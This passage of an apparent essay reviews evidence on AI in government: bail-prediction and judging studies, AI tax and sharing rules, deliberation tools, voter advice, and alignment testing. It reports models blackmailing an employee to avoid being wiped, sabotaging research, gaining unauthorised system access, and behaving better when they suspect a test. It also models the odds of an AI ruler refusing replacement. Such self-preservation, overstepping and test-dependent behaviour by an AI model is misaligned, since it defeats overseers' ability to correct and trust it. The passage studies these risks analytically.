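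A law allowing people to replace an AI ruler would not be enough by itself. People would have to find out that something had gone wrong, from sources the ruler did not control. They would also need the physical means to enforce their decision, and enough people who still knew how to run a housing department or a central bank. Checking an AI's plans is no substitute for practice at making plans. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected AI systems to become harder to replace as society came to rely on them, even if the systems stopped being obedient.

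People can rely heavily on AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the arrangement, and a loss of control can be temporary. By this standard, a city could let an AI run its housing budget for thirty years and still be in charge.

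The city could protect that position by keeping some of the work in human hands. Officials might continue to run one district in ten without the AI's help and train new staff there. If the AI was better, families in that district would be worse off and would have good reason to complain. But the city would have people able to take over the other nine districts, and an up-to-date comparison of human and AI government to show whether they needed to.

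## Experiments that compare AI with people at tasks of government

Researchers have tried AI on small parts of a government's work, such as predicting which defendants will return to court, deciding legal disputes, setting taxes, drafting statements that a divided group can accept, and advising voters. Some experiments compared AI directly with people. In every experiment, people chose the aim and the measure of success, and they never gave an AI system power over the public that they could not take back. The experiments can therefore show how well AI pursues an aim set by people, but they reveal much less about which aims it would choose or what it would do with lasting power.

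### Predicting who will return to court

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction, and the court later learns whether that prediction was right for the defendants who go home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these outcomes to compare judges with a computer program, drawing on records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the program on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, based on age, charges and criminal record. Failure to appear was the only risk New York law told judges to consider.

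On cases it had not seen, the program appeared to do much better than the judges. In a simulation, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 70. The city assigned cases more or less at random, so both groups of judges saw similar people. The researchers could take the 80 defendants whom the lenient judges released, use the program to choose ten of them to jail, and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom the strict judges released. Everyone in both groups of 70 had been released,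 so their outcomes are on record.

This method can test only decisions to jail additional defendants. The headline figures also include people whom judges jailed but the program would have released. The researchers estimated these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If the judges had noticed signs of danger that were missing from the records, the estimates would make the program look better than it was. The gains remained when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, but nobody can check how much riskier they were. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about every method of estimating these missing outcomes.

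A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either releases a defendant on a promise to return or demands a cash deposit. In about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that uses age and criminal history.

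Nobody could know how defendants who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. But because chance decided which hearings came with advice, about the same share of defendants, p, would have misbehaved in both groups if released without bail. Let b be the share who had to pay bail, and m the share who went free without it and misbehaved. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who misbehaves, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved:

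errors = m + (b − (p − m)) = b + 2m − p

Nobody knows p, but it cancels when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. The trial can therefore show whether advice reduced errors, but not how many the judge made.

The recommendation made no measurable difference. The judge demanded bail in about 25% of hearings with or without it, and departed from it in 25% of the hearings where it was visible. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated that replacing the judge with the recommendation would have led to more errors about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly because it would have demanded bail from people who would have done neither. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse.

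The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The New York program learned complicated patterns from local cases, whereas the Wisconsin score adds up points for nine factors. Officials in Wisconsin also chose how much risk should trigger a demand for bail. A cautious threshold produces more unnecessary demands for bail, however good the predictions are, and the trial's error rate counts each one as equal to a missed court date. So a policy that people built into the algorithm may explain some of its poor result.

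Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found mixed results when algorithms were compared with judges, and at most modest effects when algorithms advised them. Judges often override the advice, perhaps because they know something useful that the data leaves out, such as a gang tattoo, or perhaps because they are tired. The review found only one real criminal-justice system, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used advanced machine learning to predict risk. New York's result is still mainly evidence of what such a program could do, and only for the predictive part of the decision. The decision also requires a judgment about how many innocent people to jail to prevent one missed hearing, which is not a prediction.

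### Applying the law

Large language models can also decide cases that require interpreting the law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. A general had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether a conviction required proof that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some versions of the case file contained a precedent that favoured conviction, and others contained one that favoured acquittal. The versions also differed in whether they described the general as remorseful and later working for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and mocking the court.

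The general's remorse seemed to influence the judges, though it was not supposed to matter legally. When the precedent favoured conviction and the general was remorseful, about 40% of judges upheld the conviction, compared with 91% of students and all 25 runs of GPT-4o. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran then told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. The model acknowledged the general's good works but still gave them no weight.

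War-crimes appeals are unusual, and judges could reject this precedent. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a much more ordinary dispute. It repeated an experiment by the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 61 federal judges considered a car accident. The judges had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would award an injured passenger her full damages of $750,000, or Kansas law, which capped the award at $250,000.

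In some versions the case was in a Wyoming court, which must use the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in a South Dakota court, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. The judges followed the law, as the designers defined it, 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs.

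Posner and Saran also tested other models:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Copies of a model share its faults, so an appeal from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another would achieve nothing. For the same reason, GPT-5's 200 runs are closer to one judge answering 200 times than to 200 judges agreeing.

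The judges applied the Kansas cap less often than the law required, in 31% of cases rather than 46%. In the two South Dakota versions where the law pointed to the cap, only 18% and 33% of judges applied it. Many judges apparently thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and South Dakota's vague standard let them avoid the cap. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were mistakes, because the standard lists several considerations and a judge could reasonably weigh them differently. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. The real gap between them and GPT-5 may therefore be much smaller than 48 points.

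Whether strict rule-following, which lawyers call formalism, makes a better judge depends partly on what one thinks judges are for. A formalist judge treats similar people alike and lets drivers and insurers know in advance what an accident will cost. If an elected legislature has capped damages, a judge who dislikes the cap has no obvious right to override it. A judge who lets a person's remorse affect a ruling may also be influenced by irrelevant details, such as an expensive suit.

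Legal realists reply that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so judges have to prevent some of the injustices that follow from applying rules literally. Courts have also improved the law by resisting it. Kansas's supreme court struck down the damages cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. However, a court that strikes down a cap gives its reasons in public, so other people can answer them, which they cannot do when a judge avoids a cap by choosing another state's law and does not mention the cap.

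Formalism seems more attractive when people can change the rules. A strict AI judge under an elected legislature would carry out the voters' decisions, including any decision to repeal a bad law. Under a dictator, or an AI ruler that wrote its own laws, the same judge would enforce unjust laws without the reluctance that sometimes leads human officials to refuse. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, reports that he does not expect AI to replace judges soon.

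### Designing taxes and sharing rules

Governments have to make rules as well as apply them. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented the AI Economist, a system that learned to set income taxes in a simulated economy. The workers in this economy were programs that gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. Some were much better builders than others, and each learned to balance income against effort.

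A planner program set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learned by reinforcement learning, from the results of the tax rates it tried. Its reward was

equality × productivity

where productivity was total income, and equality ran from 0, if one worker had everything, to 1, if all had the same. The workers kept adapting to the taxes while the planner adapted to the workers. Some learned to earn a lot in one tax period and very little in the next to reduce their bills, and the planner had to find rates that still worked.

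The planner scored about 16% higher than the best of the alternatives, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It taxed the highest incomes more than that formula did and gave larger subsidies to the poor. But its reward, total income multiplied by equality, already contained a political decision about how much income to give up for equality. The planner would prefer an economy with an income of 80 and equality of 0.7, which scores 56, to one with an income of 100 and equality of 0.5, which scores 50. Many voters would refuse to give up a fifth of total income for that much more equality, and the planner's training gave it no way to determine whether they were right.

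Zheng and colleagues also tested a tax policy that their AI system had learned by trial and error on paid human participants in a simplified version of the game. The policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula, a leading one, so it lost its earlier lead on that measure. It did better than the formula on a measure that gave extra weight to people with low incomes.

Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) had the players themselves judge the results of rules for dividing a common fund. Four people received different numbers of coins, typically one rich player and three poorer ones. Each decided how many coins to put into the fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then determined each player's share. Everyone does best if all contribute, but each player is tempted to keep their own coins and still benefit from what the others contribute.

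The researchers first recorded people playing under various rules, then trained programs to imitate how those people contributed and voted. A second program designed sharing rules for these simulated players and was rewarded for each vote it won. Finally, new human players tried the resulting rule and a rival one, and voted on which to use in a further round for real money.

The AI's rule won a majority of votes against each of three standard rules. The first divided the fund equally, the second paid players in proportion to how many coins they contributed, and the third paid them according to the share of their own coins they contributed. The AI's rule was closest to the third, but it gave the rich player almost nothing unless that player contributed about half of their coins. Players voted on only two rules at a time, so Arrow's theorem, which concerns choices among three or more options,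 did not apply.

This comes closer than the tax experiment to letting the public choose the aim, since the AI had to discover what people considered fair. However, the three poorer players outnumbered the rich one, so a program rewarded for votes can gain them by favouring the three at the rich player's expense, whether or not that is fair. The rich player lost a few coins, but a government that maximised votes in the same way could seriously harm a small minority, which is why democracies also have rights that a majority cannot easily remove.

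In 2025 Koster and colleagues published a follow-up study in which the AI managed a shared pool of resources and tried to maximise the players' total return. Its policy was generous when the pool was full and temporarily cut off people who gave nothing back. Players received more under this policy than under the standard rules, and the returns were divided more equally. The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly and that people could understand. Players preferred the simpler rule. A city could likewise use AI to find a good housing rule without putting the AI in office, since the council would write down, debate and pass the rule itself.

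### Finding words that a group can accept

In politics, people revise proposals as well as vote on them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built an AI mediator to help with revision. They named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who based democratic legitimacy on free discussion. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in small groups that considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

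Each member first wrote a private opinion. A language model turned these into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms of it, which the system used along with the original opinions to draft new statements, and it chose among these in the same way. The system was designed to produce statements that the members would endorse.

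For comparison, human mediators wrote statements from the same opinions and received a bonus if the group liked the result. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together after the process. The winning statements kept to the majority's view but included points from people who disagreed with it.

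A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional mediator might well have beaten the AI. But professionals are expensive, and the AI could serve thousands of groups at once. The more serious worry about the objective is that people may endorse a statement because it is vague or leaves out the question they disagree about most. A group that agrees to "support affordable homes while protecting local character" still hasn't decided whether to build the flats. The system also could not check whether the opinions it worked from were factually correct.

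*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include several of the Habermas Machine's developers, mentions a related risk that AI summaries will omit essential details or distort what people meant. It also describes an experiment in which AI had a smaller role. American voters who disagreed about gun control discussed it online, and a language model suggested less hostile ways to phrase their messages. They accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time. When they did, conversations improved and people showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. The voters didn't have to reach an agreement, so the experiment is weaker evidence that AI can help people govern, but the AI also had less opportunity to distort their views.

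### Advising voters

AI systems can also influence a government by telling people how to vote. In the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of eleven parties to invented voters (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026). The 36,300 voter profiles each gave a sex, a region and a type of area, and most also gave an opinion on a single issue. No human advisers took part, so the study compared the recommendations for profiles that gave an opinion with those for profiles that didn't.

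A voter's opinions strongly affected which party the models recommended. If a voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. If a voter wanted to ban corporate donations to politicians, the increase was 34 to nearly 100 points. Yet other parties on the left, such as the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test in March with four more powerful models, including one from Anthropic, they found the same pattern.

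The pattern did not hold for every left-leaning opinion. Wanting to remove the sales tax on food raised the Communist Party's chances of being recommended by six points at most. GPT-5 Mini recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party to most voters who wanted more foreign workers. When voters stated no opinion, three of the five models often recommended the Liberal Democratic Party and only one recommended the Communist Party with any frequency, so the models were not simply biased to the left.

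Miyazaki and Hall attribute the results to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' software. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several models. In a separate test, models sometimes classified parties' own pages as news media. This mistake is understandable with Akahata, which has a masthead and editorials like other news sites.

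This explanation is plausible, but the citations only partly support it. The two versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, in 48% and 41% of answers, yet they moved furthest towards the Communists on the constitution. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites and moved less. The models may also have learned during training to associate certain opinions with the Communist Party. Miyazaki and Hall say that the citation patterns do not explain the differences between models.

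The models knew only one of the voter's opinions and had to choose between several parties that fitted it. A good human adviser would probably ask what else the voter cared about. The models guessed instead, and models from three competing companies tended to guess the same way. A rule requiring them to agree would not catch this kind of shared error.

Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) suggests that election authorities should publish the parties' positions in a form that AI can read. Better sources would fix errors of fact, but Hall distinguishes those errors from the problem of how an AI should turn a voter's values into advice, which would remain even if AI could read every newspaper's archive. For example, a voter who opposes both nuclear power and higher taxes may find no party that agrees on both, and a complete list of party positions would not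 show which issue matters more to that voter.

### Societies of AI agents

In the experiments described so far, AI performed one task at a time, but researchers have also built small societies in which AI agents make the rules and are subject to them. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues presented GovSim, in which five agents run by the same language model share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and discuss the results. The remaining fish then breed, but if the agents have caught too many, the stock collapses permanently.

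Most models destroyed the stock. Even the best model preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, so their failure is poor evidence about current ones. But the set-up remains useful because a group can destroy the stock even when each agent acts sensibly and politely, and no test of a single agent would reveal this.

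The same year, the start-up Altera put about 30 agents in the computer game Minecraft under a constitution that required them to pay tax. The agents could propose changes and vote on them. The company also planted a few influential agents who argued for or against taxation, and the others amended the law as those agents wanted, then changed how much they paid. The agents could evidently run a simple legislature, but a few agents with instructions from outside could easily steer it.

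In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues also studied taxation, using a simulation called the LLM Economist. Language models played up to 100 workers, with ages, jobs and incomes based on US census data, while another language model acted as the government and proposed tax rates. Its taxes produced more total welfare in the simulation than Saez's formula did. Welfare rose further when the simulated workers could vote at regular intervals, which slightly supports keeping elections even under an AI government.

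Researchers can use these simulated societies to try policies that no real country would risk, because a collapse hurts no one. But language models play both the government and the governed, so an error in how they simulate people's responses to taxes would distort every run. To find such an error, researchers would have to compare the simulated workers with real ones. Zheng and colleagues did this when they tried their taxes on people, and the lead over Saez's formula disappeared.

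## Tests of whether training produces the intended values

The AI Economist optimized a formula with two terms, equality and productivity. Nobody has such a formula for good government. Companies that make language models instead describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave, train it towards that description, and test the result. These tests bear directly on the selection claim because they show how reliably developers can give a system the values they chose and how well they can tell whether they succeeded.

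### Rules and examples

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, with rules on matters ranging from refusing requests to showing empathy. Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude sets out how Claude should act and why. Developers must turn these documents into training material before they can affect a model's behavior.

One way to teach a model the intended values is to have another AI write thousands of essays and stories in which an AI behaves as the document asks. The new model then learns to predict this text, as it earlier learned to predict books and websites. Another way is to collect conversations in which an assistant behaves well and train the model to respond similarly. Developers can also have the model try many answers, use a second model to score them, and adjust the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To teach an AI housing official not to favour some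 applicants over others, a city might use essays on why favouritism is wrong, transcripts of an official turning down a friend, and practice decisions that a second model scores for fairness.

Training can produce behavior that conflicts with a developer's written rules. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with people, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

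### Which training carried over

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's emails. They show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this misbehavior. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act by itself with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, which probably included a lot of science fiction about disloyal machines. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that its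 good behavior may have been partly tied to the name "Claude".

The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas like the ones in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never misbehaved. This barely reduced misbehaviour. They then used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, and finally tried a quite different set of conversations. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

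| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading someone's supervision, and the assistant helps them think it through. The AI itself faces no dilemma and takes no action. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of lookalike dilemmas, and it used one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of many kinds of misconduct. Training on lookalike dilemmas improved scores on the original tests but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits.

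The same thing had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released. The company trained it on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the new methods. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it removes the behavior that would have alerted people to the problem and leaves most of the problem in place. A city could make the same mistake if it trained an AI official on bribery cases, tested it only on more bribery cases, and never noticed that it gave the best flats to party members.

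Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the training material. It cut misbehaviour on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

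The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly gentle test because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Training that rewards cheating could have a different result, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat under it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents devising training to reduce such failures, but the company did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An AI planner that a city kept training on its housing results would undergo that kind of learning.

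Two findings in *Teaching Claude Why* are less encouraging than its main results. Models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and the gap was still there in Opus 4.5. They may have learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude without adopting it. The method also depends heavily on the model that writes or selects the training examples. Claude wrote the advice conversations, then revised its answers to fit the constitution better. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. When the researchers instead chose training examples with the model that normally scored Claude's answers, the rate was above 15%. They think this scorer, like Claude, had a poor idea of what good conduct looked like in these dilemmas, which would mean that the method can preserve faults the two models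 share.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This fits what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on lookalike dilemmas. Their better results show the effects of training can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's remark suggests developers can't count on it. Choosing the best of many training sets by test score also overstates how well the chosen set works, though the broader audit partly corrects for that. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to stronger models. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing cases in which leading models from several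 developers sabotaged code or helped with fraud.

### Checking models against their makers' rules

A broader check is to go through a company's published rules one by one. Ahmed and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, a company's model should follow the company's own rules as judged by the company's own model. They took 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. For each rule, GPT-4.1 invented situations to test it and wrote questions, and the researchers kept 20 of the questions. One OpenAI rule calls for rational optimism, so a test question might come from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. Sixteen models answered the 2,360 questions, and a judge model marked whether each answer followed the rule.

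Anthropic's models followed the company's rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The scores changed little when models from all three companies acted as judges.

The researchers chose questions that would draw out bad answers as well as good ones, so these figures don't mean that Claude broke its rules in a fifth of ordinary conversations. Google's score is also hard to compare with the others. The rules used for its Gemini models came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini to follow them. All the models tested date from 2025 or before, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

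The rules themselves can be badly written. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm tells the model to help prevent it, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, the judges marked them down. Ahmed and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use rules like this one as rewards in training. A model rewarded by these judges would learn to give a disclaimer and generic advice to someone whose friend had stopped breathing. People writing rules for an AI government would face this problem with every law, and their drafting errors would do more harm if the system were very obedient.

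One of SpecEval's sample questions is whether superintelligent AI should take control of human affairs. A judge can check the answer against the company's rules, and if the company changed its position on handing control to AI, the correct answer could change too. But this tests only how a model answers questions about power. In the blackmail test, a model could evidently recognize the rule and still break it. It could write that its plan might count as blackmail, then carry on because it gave its goal priority.

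### When a model suspects a test

Both kinds of test assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

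A model that considers whether a situation is a test may dismiss the idea, or may behave just as well either way, but examiners can't assume so. If they ran 1,000 tests and the model suspected nothing in 4% of them, only 40 would clearly show how it acts when it takes a situation to be real. A model that misbehaved in 5% of the situations it took to be real would have about a 13% chance of behaving well in all 40. It would have almost no chance of behaving well in 1,000 such situations. The 40 might also be unusually dull cases, which would explain why the model didn't suspect anything.

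There is direct evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment dropped to 0%. Researchers then found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model was working. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate could be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, or lower, if interfering with the model caused some of the misconduct. Either way, the 0% was misleading. Anthropic had trained this same model on dilemmas resembling its tests, which may have helped teach it to recognise tests.

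A model that treats every situation as a possible test might also behave well in real use. This is somewhat reassuring for an assistant, which can rarely be sure who is watching, but much less so for a ruler, because a system that had run a country's courts and power stations for five years would have overwhelming evidence that its situation was real.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

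### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods can be used to study a model without relying on its behavior. One method uses a pair of models. The first describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training them together teaches the first model to write descriptions that keep more of the information in the pattern.

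Researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the method detected unspoken awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test, so reading its output alone would have revealed nothing. The method also detected apparent awareness in 4% of cases from ordinary use, which served as a control, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence. But the readings changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the method was detecting something real.

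The same audit traced the model's unexplained replies in Russian to badly formatted training data. Developers who know the cause can fix the data, whereas training the model not to reply in Russian may only hide the problem.

In choosing a ruler, these tests would be most valuable for telling apart systems that act alike for different reasons, such as a planner that wants to house families and one that wants to please officials. If researchers could see that the second planner's decisions depended on what its supervisors would like, they would not have to wait for the two planners to act differently.

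Nobody can yet reliably test whether training has instilled something as broad as a ruler's aims. Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show what the model does with it, just as an official might think about bribery while refusing a bribe or while asking for one. The tools are also still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. The original averaged measurements from many places in a text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the result.

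Lindsey's team has for now put aside its long-term aim of fully understanding these networks to focus on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This makes sense when models are already causing incidents, including four Anthropic has examined in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. But a city that wanted to appoint a permanent ruler would need something closer to full understanding.

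### Why outside reviewers thought the risk was low

Anthropic combines evidence of this kind in reports on the danger from its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models' misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

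In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is "low" because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the faults it knows about should do little harm, and severe unknown faults are unlikely. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful for catching errors but can hardly count as independent.

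METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

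The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Citizens deciding whether to accept an AI official would normally see only the public version.

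Their reason for agreeing does not help someone choosing a ruler. If a model is safe mainly because it couldn't do much damage, its record is weak evidence about its values, and the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A system able to govern a country better than people do would have to be very capable, and its office would also give it the means to do harm.

### From assistant to ruler

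In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), considered whether he would choose the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human. He called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

That is a striking judgement from someone whose job is to look for faults in such models. But the median human is a low standard for a ruler. Few countries would give permanent power to a citizen picked at random, and well-governed countries rely on elections, courts and a free press as well as on the character of individuals.

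Good conduct in an assistant also consists largely of deference. Of the instructions Kutasov and colleagues used to generate good conduct in the lookalike dilemmas, the most successful was to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. After the advice training, a model facing the wipe reasoned that the company's new leaders had a right to different priorities and accepted the decision. These dispositions suit an adviser or an official well, but a final ruler has nobody above it to defer to. The tests therefore leave out much of what a ruler would have to do, such as deciding whose homes to demolish for a railway when every choice hurts someone.

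A ruler would also need to accept replacement far more reliably than an assistant, although this is where the two jobs overlap most. The best training in *Teaching Claude Why* left a misbehaviour rate of about 1%. If an AI ruler had to submit to a vote every year and had a 1% chance of refusing each time, it would have about a 39% chance of refusing at least once in fifty years. Real refusals would not be independent, and the 1% comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model. But someone else can usually switch off an assistant that refuses to shut down, whereas a single refusal might be enough to keep a ruler in power.

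The advice experiment is still the best reason for optimism. Models that had only advised other people behaved better when they had to act themselves, so values can carry over between roles. The researchers could confirm this because they could put the model in the second role, watch what it did, and retrain it if it failed. If the model were a ruler whom nobody could overrule, they could still put it in the role and watch it, but they couldn't retrain it if it failed.

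## What happened when governments let software decide

Governments have already let software far simpler than today's AI make binding decisions about people. Inquiries, courts and auditors have recorded how officials chose, supervised and eventually corrected it. Correcting software in use takes more than retraining a model that fails a test, because somebody first has to notice that the software is failing, admit it and stop it.

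### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Each person's payment depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided this total evenly between the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their earnings, or repay the difference in benefits.

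Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She reported everything correctly. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation implies that she hid A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from five years earlier.

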